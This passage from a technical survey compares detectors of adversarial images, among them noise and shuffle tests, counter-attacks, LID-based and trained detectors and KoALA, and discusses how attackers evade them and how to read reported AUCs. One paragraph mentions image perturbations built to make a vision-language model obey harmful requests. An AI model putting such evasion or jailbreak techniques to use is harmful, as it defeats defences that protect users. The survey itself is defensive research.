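| VGG-16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

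These rates are very high for a bounded attack, and closeness to the decision boundary does not explain them. On a CIFAR-10 network, Roth and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37 for PGD images and 0.27 for clean ones, yet noise still moved the PGD images' scores in a recognisable direction. A disturbance test can therefore detect a bounded attack even when the attack pushes an image well past the boundary.

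The ImageNet experiments did not include an optimised attack. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the results were:

| Attack | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 4.8% | 91.6% |

The optimised attack was the hardest of the three to detect, the opposite of the result for feature squeezing. The gap would probably be larger at equal false-positive rates, because the Carlini–Wagner test flagged about five times as many clean images. Roth and colleagues calibrated the detector on ℓ∞ perturbations and expect that calibrating it on ℓ2 ones would improve it.

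To test an attacker who prepares for the noise, Roth and colleagues ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, which favours perturbations that still work when noise is added. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the detector caught 71.4% to 81.3% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 2.8% to 4.5% of clean ones. More than a quarter of the attacked images evaded detection on the strongest network, although Roth and colleagues claim in their introduction that an attacker who knows about the detector cannot evade it.

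The noise covariance used in the USAD batch test also measures how an image responds to noise, but it needs a group of images to compare.

### Shuffling the picture

ShuffleDetect rearranges the image instead of adding noise. It cuts a 224×224 image into 16 square patches of 56×56 pixels, puts them in a random order and classifies the result. It repeats this with up to 100 different orders and flags the image as adversarial if the share of orders in which the label differs from that of the unshuffled image exceeds a threshold. For example, if the label changes in 93 of 100 orders, the detector flags the image at a threshold of 0.91 but not at 0.95.

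Chitic and colleagues assume that shuffling damages the perturbation more than the picture's content. Each patch remains intact, so fur or feathers stay recognisable, whereas a perturbation computed for the whole image may depend on its parts working together. The assumption is less plausible for objects that the classifier recognises by their overall shape.

They started from 100 photographs, ten from each of ten ImageNet classes, and attacked ten convolutional networks. For untargeted attacks, the average detection rates in *ShuffleDetect* were:

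| Images | Kind of attack | Flagged at 0.51 | Flagged at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Bounded | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| BIM | Bounded | 83.8% | 59.3% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | Bounded | 83.8% | 59.2% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | Bounded | 79.0% | 51.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | Usually optimised | 90.3% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool | Optimised | 95.8% | 82.1% |
| Clean | – | 32.7% | 15.0% |

DeepFool was the easiest attack to detect at both thresholds, as one would expect if it stops close to the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner row is harder to interpret because Chitic and colleagues describe a limit on the largest pixel change in all their attacks, so this one may have run with that limit. They also did not match perturbation sizes across attacks, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of stopping early.

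The detector's weakness is false alarms. It rejects about a third of clean photographs at the lower threshold and 15% at the higher one (8% to 23% across the networks). A system that receives mostly clean images would therefore raise far more false alarms than correct ones, although Chitic and colleagues describe the false-positive rates as low.

Targeted attacks were much easier to detect. At a threshold of 0.91, the detector flagged 99.1% of images made with targeted BIM, compared with 59.3% for untargeted BIM. The targets were unrelated to the pictures, such as "pirate" for a brown bear. An untargeted attack often produces a related label, which the model may still predict after the picture is shuffled. The targeted attacks were also harder to carry out, since BIM succeeded in 580 of 1,000 attempts, compared with 946 for the untargeted version. Many of the successful images may therefore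 have ended only just inside the target class.

### Attacking the image again

A second attack searches directly for a nearby decision boundary, which random disturbances find only by luck. In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) run a Carlini–Wagner attack on every suspect image and measure the size of the new perturbation. If the image has already been through such an attack, it should lie close to a boundary, so the second perturbation should be tiny.

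On the example classifier, the ℓ2 distance back to the boundary is the absolute margin divided by 54.7:

| Image | Margin | Size of the second perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 0.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | just below 0 | almost 0 |
| Sign step of 4/255 | −207 | 3.8 |

The detector perfectly separates the Carlini–Wagner image from the clean one. But it flags only images with small distances, and the norm-bounded image has a larger distance than the clean one, so the detector treats it as even safer.

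Worzyk and Kramer proposed the idea in 2018, before the Wuppertal paper, and another group developed a version that measures the change in the classifier's probabilities. Rottmann and colleagues note that these earlier detectors were much more reliable against strong attacks with very small perturbations, such as Carlini–Wagner, than against weaker ones, and they prove why this happens.

**The theorem.** The proof covers the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 on a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within each of finitely many pieces of the image space. The argument has four steps:

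1. *The first attack settles on the boundary.* Once the image is inside the wrong class, the error term is zero and only the size term remains, which pulls the image back towards the original. The attack therefore cannot come to rest there. If it succeeds, it converges to a point x* on the decision boundary.
2. *The attack stops near that point.* After enough iterations, its final image lies within a small distance ε of x*.
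3. *The second attack stays nearby.* Rottmann and colleagues show that if the second attack drifts to between 2ε and 3ε from x*, its next step brings it closer again. It therefore crosses the boundary without ever going further than 3ε from x*. Since it started within ε of x*, the second perturbation has a norm of at most 4ε.
4. *The distances separate.* As the first attack runs for longer, ε shrinks to zero and so does the second perturbation. A clean image almost never lies exactly on a boundary, so its distance stays above zero. The AUC therefore approaches 100%.

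Steps 2 and 3 need further assumptions. The region within 3ε of x* must contain only pieces of the network that touch x*. The margin must have a non-zero gradient in every piece, and the edges between pieces must not coincide with the decision boundary. The second attack must also use small enough steps, give enough weight to the error term and stop as soon as it crosses the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues argue that the conditions on the gradients and edges hold for almost any network trained in the usual way.

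The theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the number of iterations a particular network needs. It also assumes that the attacker minimises the perturbation as far as possible, so it doesn't cover an attacker who stops early or deliberately goes past the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues do not claim that the detector is impossible to bypass.

Saving the image as an ordinary file also moves it away from x*, because pixel values are rounded to whole brightness steps. On the example classifier, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation has a margin of −14 after rounding. Its distance to the boundary is 0.26 instead of almost zero, still well below the clean image's 0.91.

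**The experiments.** Rottmann and colleagues first checked the theorem on a network with only two inputs and eight hidden units, where they could compute the pieces directly. The detector reached a perfect AUC. They then tested larger networks, for which they could not check the assumptions. For ImageNet, they used an Inception network, 500 clean photographs and 500 attacked versions of different photographs, with 1,000 iterations for each attack. When both attacks used the same norm, the results were:

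| Norm | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, ImageNet | Attacked ImageNet images that returned to their original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 91.9% | 98.7% | 100% |
| ℓ2 | 99.1% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 96.3% | 95.6% | 97.6% |

The highest AUC in the abstract, 99.73%, comes from a pair of attacks in different norms. The theorem covers only ℓ2, for which the AUC on ImageNet is 96.0%. If the distances followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would mean catching about 80% of the attacked images at a false-positive rate of 5%. When the two attacks used different norms, the AUCs on ImageNet were still between 94.6% and 99.7%, so the defender does not need to know which norm the attacker chose.

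The paper's error counts on CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. For one ℓ2 threshold, the text gives 16 false alarms and 56 missed attacks among 10,000 images, while the table lists 208 and 183. The table's counts agree with the 96% accuracy it lists.

Rottmann and colleagues also tried targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. These were slightly easier to detect than untargeted ones, but the share of images that returned to their original label fell from 99.9% to 73.3%. With many classes, the smallest change that moves an image out of the wrong class can move it into a third class, so the method is more reliable for detecting attacks than for recovering the original label.

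None of these experiments included a bounded attack. The detector is also slow because it runs a full attack on every image it checks. By comparison, ShuffleDetect needs at most 100 extra classifications, and feature squeezing needs only a few.

### Hiding the signal with a higher κ

An attacker can avoid the boundary by raising κ, which forces the image further into the wrong class. On the example classifier, the cost is easy to calculate:

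| κ | ℓ2 norm | Compared with κ = 0 | Distance back to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 times | 0.09 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.2 times | 0.20 |
| 50 | 1.83 | 2 times | 0.91 |
| 207 | 4.7 | 5.1 times | 3.8 |

At κ = 5, the perturbation is only 10% larger, and the adversarial image's label almost never changes under noise. The attacker needs κ = 50 and a perturbation with twice the norm to make the adversarial image look exactly like the clean one in a counter-attack test.

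The attacker can usually succeed with a lower κ and a smaller perturbation, because a detector must accept clean images that lie near a boundary. If 5% of clean images have distances below 0.20, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 5% cannot exceed 0.20. The attacker then needs only κ = 11 and a perturbation 22% larger.

Many perturbations would be too small for a simple noise estimate to find even if their norm were doubled. For Carlini and Wagner's easiest ImageNet targets, doubling the norm would raise the root-mean-square change to only about a third of a brightness step per value.

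It is less clear whether real networks behave this way. Rottmann and colleagues set κ to 0 and left higher values for future work, though they expect some of the signal to remain at those values. In Puccetti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, feature squeezing caught most Carlini–Wagner images but very few elastic-net images, with κ as high as 50 in both attacks. So raising κ does not reliably hide an image from feature squeezing, and detection rates can be low even without a high κ.

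Pushing an image further from the decision boundary may work less well against the log-odds test, because the test caught PGD images that lay further from a boundary than clean ones. An attacker can target the test more directly by averaging the loss over noisy copies of the image, which optimises for resistance to noise as well as distance from the boundary.

### Setting a limit on both sides

If bounded images lie too far from the boundary and optimised ones too close, a detector can check for both, as Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019) do in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. Their detector checks whether random noise changes the prediction, which should not happen with a clean image. It also checks whether an attack can quickly find an adversarial image nearby. This should be easy from a clean image, so the detector treats the classifier's usual vulnerability as a sign that the image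 is genuine.

An attacker who wants to pass both checks has conflicting aims. Moving the image deeper into the wrong class makes it resistant to noise, but may also make it unusually hard to attack again. Staying close to the boundary has the opposite effect.

Suppose the detector accepts only images whose distance to the example classifier's boundary is between 0.20 and 1.50. It rejects the Carlini–Wagner image with κ = 0, whose distance is almost zero, and the image made with a sign step of 4/255, whose distance is 3.8. It accepts the clean image, whose distance is 0.91. But it also accepts any Carlini–Wagner image with κ between 11 and 82, and any sign-step image with a budget between about 0.95/255 and 2.05/255, so an attacker who knows the limits can make an adversarial image that the detector accepts.

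The test can work against such an attacker only if, on a real network, nearly all wrongly classified images that resist noise are too far from any other class to fall within the limits. Roth and colleagues' measurements point in this direction, but the average distance for PGD images was only about a third larger than for clean ones. Distances for clean photographs probably vary by more than that, since some photographs are obvious and others ambiguous, so limits wide enough to accept most of them would also accept many PGD images.

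## Training a detector and checking it on the other kind of attack

A defender can measure many properties of clean and attacked images and train a small classifier to separate the two, instead of choosing the limits of a two-sided boundary test by hand. Detectors built this way have some of the highest detection rates in the literature, but the rule they learn depends on the attacks in the training set. A detector trained only on bounded attacks may rely on changes to the image that optimised attacks don't make.

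### How training works

1. Divide the clean photographs into training, validation and test groups.
2. Attack the photographs within each group, so that no test image shares its source photograph with a training image.
3. Compute the same features for every clean and attacked image, from the pixels or from the values inside the classifier.
4. Rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the clean training images.
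5. Train a small model to separate the two classes. Logistic regression adds up the features with learned weights. Random forests and XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, can learn more complicated rules.
6. Set the threshold for an alarm on the validation images.

The example classifier shows how a detector trained on one kind of attack can miss the other. Suppose the only feature is the absolute margin. A detector trained on clean images and sign-step images flags anything above the midpoint between 50 and 207. A detector trained on Carlini–Wagner images with κ = 0 flags anything below 25.

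| Image | Absolute margin | Trained on sign steps | Trained on Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | accepted | accepted |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0 | missed | flagged |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 50 | missed | missed |
| Sign step of 4/255 | 207 | flagged | missed |

Each detector perfectly separates clean images from images altered by the attack it was trained on. On the other attack, its AUC is 0%, far below the 50% expected by chance, because it gives every attacked image a lower attack score than any clean image.

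In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Ma, Li and colleagues tested a detector on CIFAR-10 that uses Bayesian uncertainty, a measure of how much a network's output varies when random units are switched off. They trained it on a one-step gradient attack and tested it on a version of BIM that keeps going well past the decision boundary. The AUC was 2.65%. Only 4% of those BIM images had a higher uncertainty than normal images, compared with at least 74.7% for the other attacks. Both attacks are bounded, so a detector trained on one bounded attack can fail on another that goes further past the boundary.

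### Density, distance and dimension

Most trained detectors use scores that compare an image's features with those of clean images. In the formulas below, f(x) is the list of values that one layer of the classifier produces for image x.

**Kernel density** measures how crowded the area around an image is:

K(x) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xⱼ)‖² / h²),

summed over N clean training images xⱼ of the class that the classifier predicts. Suppose the features of three real wolves are 9, 10 and 11, and h = 4. A fourth wolf at 10 has a density of 0.96. An attacked dog that the classifier labels "wolf" but whose feature is 5 has a density of only 0.23.

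**Mahalanobis distance** allows for features that vary by different amounts:

M(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of the clean images in class c and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 10 in the first counts as 1, while a deviation of 3 in the second counts as 9. This is the score behind the detector that had a higher average AUC than A4D on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

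**Local intrinsic dimensionality** (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a space of m dimensions, the number within a distance r grows like rᵐ, so in a high-dimensional space most of the neighbours lie at almost the same distance. With d₁ to d_k as the distances to the k nearest clean images, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(dᵢ/d_k) ]⁻¹.

**MultiLID** skips the averaging and keeps all k values of −log(dᵢ/d_k) as separate features. With four neighbours, the two scores compare as follows:

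| Distances to the neighbours | multiLID | LID |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0 | 1.7 |
| 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 4 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0 | 1.7 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.36, 0.22, 0.11, 0 | 5.8 |

An image that lies far from all its neighbours, as in the last row, has a high LID. Ma and colleagues reported that adversarial images tend to have higher LIDs than normal ones. The first two images have the same LID but different multiLID values, so they can be distinguished only by multiLID.

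LID estimates are also noisy. Their standard deviation is about LID/√k, so with k = 20 neighbours, an LID of 40 has a standard deviation of about 9. The error is largest at the high values where adversarial images are most common.

### LID and the confidence of the attack

Ma and colleagues' detector computes the LID at each layer and combines the values with logistic regression. They trained it on the one-step attack and tested it on others, and found that it transferred more consistently than detectors based on kernel density or Bayesian uncertainty. They took this to suggest that different attacks lead to regions of similar dimensionality.

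Later that year, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) examined how the result depends on the confidence parameter κ. LID failed to characterise images from the elastic-net attack, even at low confidence and when the defender knew all the attack's settings. Training the detector on several confidence levels together made it perform worse. On MNIST, the detector caught only about 31% of elastic-net images made on a different network with κ = 40, and the classifier correctly labelled fewer than 1% of those the detector missed.

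The example classifier suggests why mixing confidence levels can hurt. The margin is smaller than a clean image's when κ is low and larger when κ is high. Logistic regression on one feature has a single threshold, so it cannot flag both small and large margins while accepting those in between.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) looked at LID detectors trained on FGSM and on the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack. Attacks that added a penalty for a high LID mostly failed because either the classifier kept the right label or the detector still caught the image. The paper does not treat this as evidence that the detector works, because the Carlini–Wagner attack has no size limit. A perfect search would therefore always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means that the search got stuck.

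### MultiLID on ImageNet-1K

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022) introduced MultiLID in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*. They also replaced logistic regression with a random forest, which can flag unusually low or high values.

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper's largest experiment used the official ImageNet validation photographs and a pretrained Wide-ResNet with 80% accuracy. FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack had a budget of 8/255. The optimised attacks were DeepFool, with up to 20 iterations, and ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner, with 1,000. For each image, the detector found the 20 nearest neighbours within a random group of 100 clean images at each of 17 layers, giving 340 features. They report that multiLID separated clean and attacked images with perfect AUC and F1 scores, and that ordinary LID also did well.

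This is the strongest claim for detecting optimised attacks on full ImageNet, where the Fourier and wavelet detectors performed near chance. It shows that optimised perturbations can leave a clear trace inside the network even when the pixels hardly change. But each figure comes from a detector trained on the same attack it was tested on. The test sets are also small. A detector that makes no mistakes on 400 clean images could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 0.7%.

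If a neighbour-based detector's reference group of clean images includes the photograph from which an attacked image was made, that photograph can be an extremely close neighbour of the attacked image. A clean test image has no such neighbour, so the detector may learn to recognise the presence of the source photograph instead of the attack. In the first row of the table above, adding a source photograph at a distance of 0.01 would add a multiLID value of 6.0, several times larger than any other. Testers should keep source photographs out of the reference group.

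### Filling in the transfer table

A full test trains the detector on each kind of attack and tests it on both:

| | Tested on bounded images | Tested on optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on bounded images | Familiar attack | Transfer to smaller perturbations and less overshoot |
| Trained on optimised images | Transfer to larger perturbations and more overshoot | Familiar attack |

Few studies test every pairing of training and test attacks. In 2021, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues introduced latent neighbourhood graphs, an early attempt to handle several attacks with one detector. The method links a suspect image to nearby reference images, both clean and adversarial, in the classifier's feature space. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then classifies the suspect image as clean or adversarial. Because the reference images include known attacks, the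 method still depends on which attacks the defender has collected.

### FeatureLens

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in both directions. Without using the classifier, their detector computes 51 numbers from the image: 9 from its Fourier spectrum, 39 from the strength and direction of brightness changes, 2 from edges and texture, and an MMD score against a set of normal images. A small model then makes the decision; they tried a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network and XGBoost. They compared these with two detectors that use the classifier. "Attack as detection" measures how hard it is to attack the image again, and HSGL compares which units inside the network are active.

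Each cell gives accuracy on clean and attacked images, followed by AUC:

| Detector | Trained on PGD, tested on C&W | Trained on C&W, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens, SVM | 98.0% / 98.7% | 98.4% / 98.7% |
| FeatureLens, neural network | 95.8% / 99.4% | 99.3% / 99.9% |
| FeatureLens, XGBoost | 91.6% / 99.8% | 99.4% / 99.9% |
| Attack as detection | 83.7% / 82.2% | 83.1% / 81.4% |
| HSGL | 82.4% / 81.1% | 83.2% / 82.2% |

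HSGL's accuracy was above 98% on each attack when it was trained on that attack, and about 16 percentage points lower when it was trained on the other. FeatureLens lost much less accuracy. With XGBoost, it did worse when trained on PGD and tested on Carlini–Wagner than the other way round, with accuracy falling to 91.6% while the AUC stayed at 99.8%.

A high AUC with lower accuracy means the detector still scores nearly all attacked images above clean ones, but its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose clean images score about 0, Carlini–Wagner images 4 and PGD images 10. A detector trained on PGD would have a threshold near 5 and miss the Carlini–Wagner images, while one trained on Carlini–Wagner would have a threshold near 2 and catch both. If the real scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 99.8% would allow an accuracy of about 98% with the best threshold. A defender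 would need examples of the new attack to find that threshold, and may not have them.

These numbers may not come from small optimised perturbations. FeatureLens detected Carlini–Wagner images with 99.7% accuracy when trained on the same attack, but Fourier detectors using similar information were close to chance against that attack on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet pictures. Yang and colleagues also list Carlini–Wagner among the norm-bounded attacks, and the main text gives no budgets or perturbation sizes.

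Another experiment used ImageNet photographs with perturbations designed to make a vision-language model obey harmful requests. Detection accuracy was only 86.8% at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual limit. This makes the earlier result look even stranger, because a detector that finds tiny perturbations almost perfectly should do better on large ones. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations may have been large, or the clean and attacked images may have been processed differently. A trace of processing shared by all the attacked sets would also make transfer look easy.

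The paper's proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable covers only one clean image and its attacked copy. A plane can separate any two different points, so the proof doesn't show whether a single rule works for thousands of images.

### Response profiles of a vision-language model

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, defend CLIP-style models, which classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Their detector compares the image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It turns the 70 similarities into 43 features, which fall into four main groups:

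- The average, spread and maximum within each category, and how evenly the image matches the categories.
- The consistency of related phrases. The detector links each phrase to others with a similar meaning and adds up the squared differences between linked similarities. If "dog" has a similarity of 0.30 and "puppy" 0.29, their link adds 0.0001. If "puppy" falls to 0.20, it adds 0.01.
- The Mahalanobis distance from clean images for the two strongest categories.
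- How much the similarities change when the image is shifted, blurred or changed in contrast.

A small neural network combines the features. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it on PGD images and tested it on four other attacks. They used CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, a set of 96×96 pictures in ten classes, with three image encoders: the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and the convolutional ConvNeXt. Averaged over these nine combinations, the AUCs were:

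| Tested on | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD | Range when trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4% | 96.8% | 92.2–99.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8% | 95.0% | 92.4–99.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.1% | 94.5% | 90.4–98.7% |
| Flow | 99.6% | 92.8% | 90.1–96.6% |

Flow bends the image slightly instead of adding a perturbation to each pixel. The detector lost 3.7 percentage points on the Carlini–Wagner attack and 2.8 on MI-FGSM, a close relative of PGD with the same budget. Switching from bounded to optimised images therefore reduced performance only slightly more than switching methods within the bounded kind. The detector lost least on AutoAttack, although on Tiny-ImageNet the experiment replaced the standard version with a 20-step iterative attack that probably resembles PGD closely.

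The Carlini–Wagner attack in this experiment minimises the size of the perturbation and has no fixed budget. However, Vashagh and Razavi-Far set κ to 10 and used one value of c for every image. An attack that reaches κ = 10 gives the wrong label a probability of at least 99.96% with ten classes and 99.1% with 200. These images may therefore lie as deep in the wrong class as many PGD images, so the experiment is not a strict test of images that stop at the decision boundary.

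The results for a much simpler detector, which uses only the probability of the predicted class, support this reading. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/16, its AUC for Carlini–Wagner images was 99.98%, higher than the 99.5% that the response profiles reached even when trained on the same attack. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 70.4%. This is probably because CLIP often gives the predicted class of a clean image a probability near 1 when there are ten classes, but rarely when there are 200. If so, the high κ made the attack easy to detect on Tiny-ImageNet.

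The features that measure changes when an image is shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast helped most. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5% was 74.1% with the category features alone, 88.3% with these features added and 92.9% with all features. Checking an image took about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for simpler detectors.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also compared the response profiles with older scores, using attacks that took each detector into account. On CIFAR-10, the mean AUC was 79.3% for the profiles, 69.3% for Mahalanobis distance, 68.9% for kernel density and 65.6% for LID. LID also scored lowest on STL-10.

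### Which direction fails?

The clearest failure was in FeatureLens with XGBoost, when the detector was trained on bounded images and tested on optimised ones. Performance also fell in this direction in the response-profile experiment, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test the detector trained on Carlini–Wagner images against bounded attacks, so their results don't show whether the opposite direction is easier. The two comparison detectors in the FeatureLens experiment lost about as much performance in either direction.

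Perturbation size would explain the asymmetry for detectors that respond to noise, because a detector trained on faint traces also catches strong ones, but one trained on strong traces may miss faint ones. This explanation also fits the steganalysis detectors of Bonnet and colleagues, which transferred well from FGSM to Carlini–Wagner images when both had small perturbations. For detectors that respond to the decision boundary, overshoot matters more, and transfer can fail in either direction, as it does in the margin example.

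The published data are not enough to determine how much each factor contributes, because neither FeatureLens nor the response-profile study matched the perturbations' norms or final margins. None of these transfer tests used full ImageNet-1K either. The multiLID results are on ImageNet-1K, but they are for a convolutional network and attacks the detector saw in training. The tests with vision transformers use smaller images and at most 200 classes.

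### Training on clean images only

A defender can avoid choosing attacks to train on by modelling clean images and flagging whatever looks unusual. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach because detectors trained on known attacks often fail on new ones. Their method, JTLA, finds an image's nearest clean neighbours at each layer and counts how many belong to each class. If the classifier says "wolf" but 18 of the 20 neighbours in an earlier layer are dogs, the mismatch is suspicious. JTLA converts each layer's counts into a p-value by comparing them with those of clean images that received the same label, then combines the p-values across layers. The defender also uses clean images to set the threshold, and so can aim for a 1% false-positive rate without having seen an attack.

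Leaving attacks out of the training does not make a detector equally good at finding both kinds. Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert (2019), in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, smooth an image and reduce its number of colour levels, as feature squeezing does. They then join the classifier's probabilities for the altered copies into one list and compare it with the average list for the predicted class. On a CIFAR-10 network with 77% accuracy, they measured:

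| Images | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 44.6% | 97.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 44.9% | 96.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0.9 | 63.9% | 95.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 78.9% | 67.5% |

Average confidence on clean images was 84.1%. The closer the confidence on an attack's images was to this level, the harder they were to detect. Optimised images were easier to detect here, the reverse of the pattern for pixel detectors.

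*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines a score for large perturbations with one for small perturbations. Both scores use an autoencoder, a network trained here on clean images to compress an image and rebuild it. A large perturbation should make the rebuilt image differ noticeably from the input. A small one should disappear in the rebuilding, which changes the classifier's prediction. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the pairs of scores at random and treats pairs that end up alone after a few splits as outliers. As a reason for using both scores, the paper mentions that MagNet, which relies on rebuilding error, caught 100% of FGSM images at perturbations of 32 brightness steps but only 3% at 16.

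EPS-AD, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023 and applied to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model. Such a model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. In learning to do this, it also learns the direction in which a noisy image would become more like a clean one. The expected perturbation score averages this direction over many noise levels t:

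EPS(x) = average over t of ∇ₓ log pₜ(x),

where pₜ is the probability density of clean images after noise of level t. EPS-AD then uses an MMD to compare the score with those of clean images.

If clean images follow a bell curve with standard deviation s in some direction, the score (the gradient of the log-density) at a distance a from the centre has size a/s². A change of 20 from the centre gives a score of only 0.05 where s is 20, but a change of 1 gives 4 where s is 0.5. The score can therefore be large for a small, unnatural change, which is what a detector of optimised attacks needs. In this model the score is still proportional to the size of the change, so halving the change halves the score.

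### KoALA: comparing two predictions

Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, detect attacks by classifying the same image in two ways. Both methods compare the image's features p with a typical set of features, or prototype, for each class. If they choose different classes, the detector raises the alarm. One method picks the class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(c‖p) = Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/pᵢ),

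where c is the class prototype. The other picks the class with the smallest number of clearly different features:

L₀(c, p) = number of features i with |cᵢ − pᵢ| > τμ.

Here μ is the average difference over all features, and τ is 0.75 in the experiments.

Take five features, with a "dog" prototype of (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10) and a "wolf" prototype of (0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30). The image begins clean and then receives a change of 0.01 in four features:

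| Image features | KL to dog | KL to wolf | L₀ to dog | L₀ to wolf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.45 | 2 | 4 | both say "dog" |
| 0.29, 0.31, 0.19, 0.12, 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.43 | 5 | 4 | alarm |

The small, widespread change switches the L₀ prediction to "wolf" but leaves the KL prediction unchanged. Li and Shoukry describe KL as reacting to widespread changes and L₀ as reacting to concentrated ones, but this example and the caption of one of their figures show the reverse.

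The L₀ count is an odd measure of distance because it doesn't depend on how large the differences are, so an image can be very close to the right prototype and still have a high count. Li and Shoukry therefore retrain the network on clean images until both measures usually pick the correct class.

Their theorem says that no perturbation can move both predictions to the same wrong class. It rests on four assumptions:

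1. The features of every image and prototype are positive and add up to 1.
2. The attack changes the features by a vector δ with a norm of at most ε. This limit applies to the features, not the pixels.
3. No feature changes by more than 3/16 of its clean value, so a feature of 0.10 must stay between about 0.08 and 0.12.
4. Both measures give the correct class on the clean image.

There must also be at least one feature in which the correct and the wrong prototype are far enough apart. In this argument, the attacker's limit on δ serves as an energy budget. The attacker can change the KL prediction only if δ points towards the wrong prototype, and the L₀ prediction only if δ alters a minimum number of features by a noticeable amount, which uses up part of the budget. If the gap between the prototypes is large enough, there is a value of τ for which too little of the budget remains to change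 the KL prediction as well. The attacker can then move at most one prediction to the wrong class, and the attack is detected because the two predictions disagree.

In the proof sketch, τ depends on the perturbation, but a working detector needs a τ fixed before the attack, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee holds in practice. Assumption 4 also excludes the hardest clean images, since any clean image on which the measures disagree causes a false alarm.

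With PGD at 2/255, 3,345 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images met the conditions, but only 510 of 5,000 did on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger task where the network was a CLIP vision transformer. KoALA detected every attack on images that met the conditions and 42% of attacks on the remaining CIFAR-10 images.

Over all images at 2/255, the detector with these two measures caught 81% of attacks on CIFAR-10, and its precision implies that it flagged about 5% of clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet it caught 85% but flagged about 44% of clean images, too many for most uses. A version with extra features, KoALA⁺, did better on both datasets, but its detection rate on Tiny-ImageNet is given as 94% in the abstract and 88% in the results table.

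All the attacks in these experiments, including the one labelled CW, had an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 or 4/255. The theorem does not depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation, so it would cover an optimised attack that meets the same conditions, but Li and Shoukry did not test one.

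## Judging a claimed detection rate

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. KoALA's 85% detection rate on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, came with false alarms on about 44% of clean images. Many papers report only an AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds, but a defender has to choose one. A reader can estimate the detection rate at that threshold from the AUC by assuming a distribution for the scores.

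### From an AUC to a detection rate

We assume that, after rescaling, the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that those of attacked images follow another with a mean of d and the same standard deviation. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

1. Find d. The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean one has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so AUC = Φ(d/√2) and d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC).
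2. Find the threshold t. For a false-positive rate of 1%, 99% of clean scores must lie below it, so t = Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.
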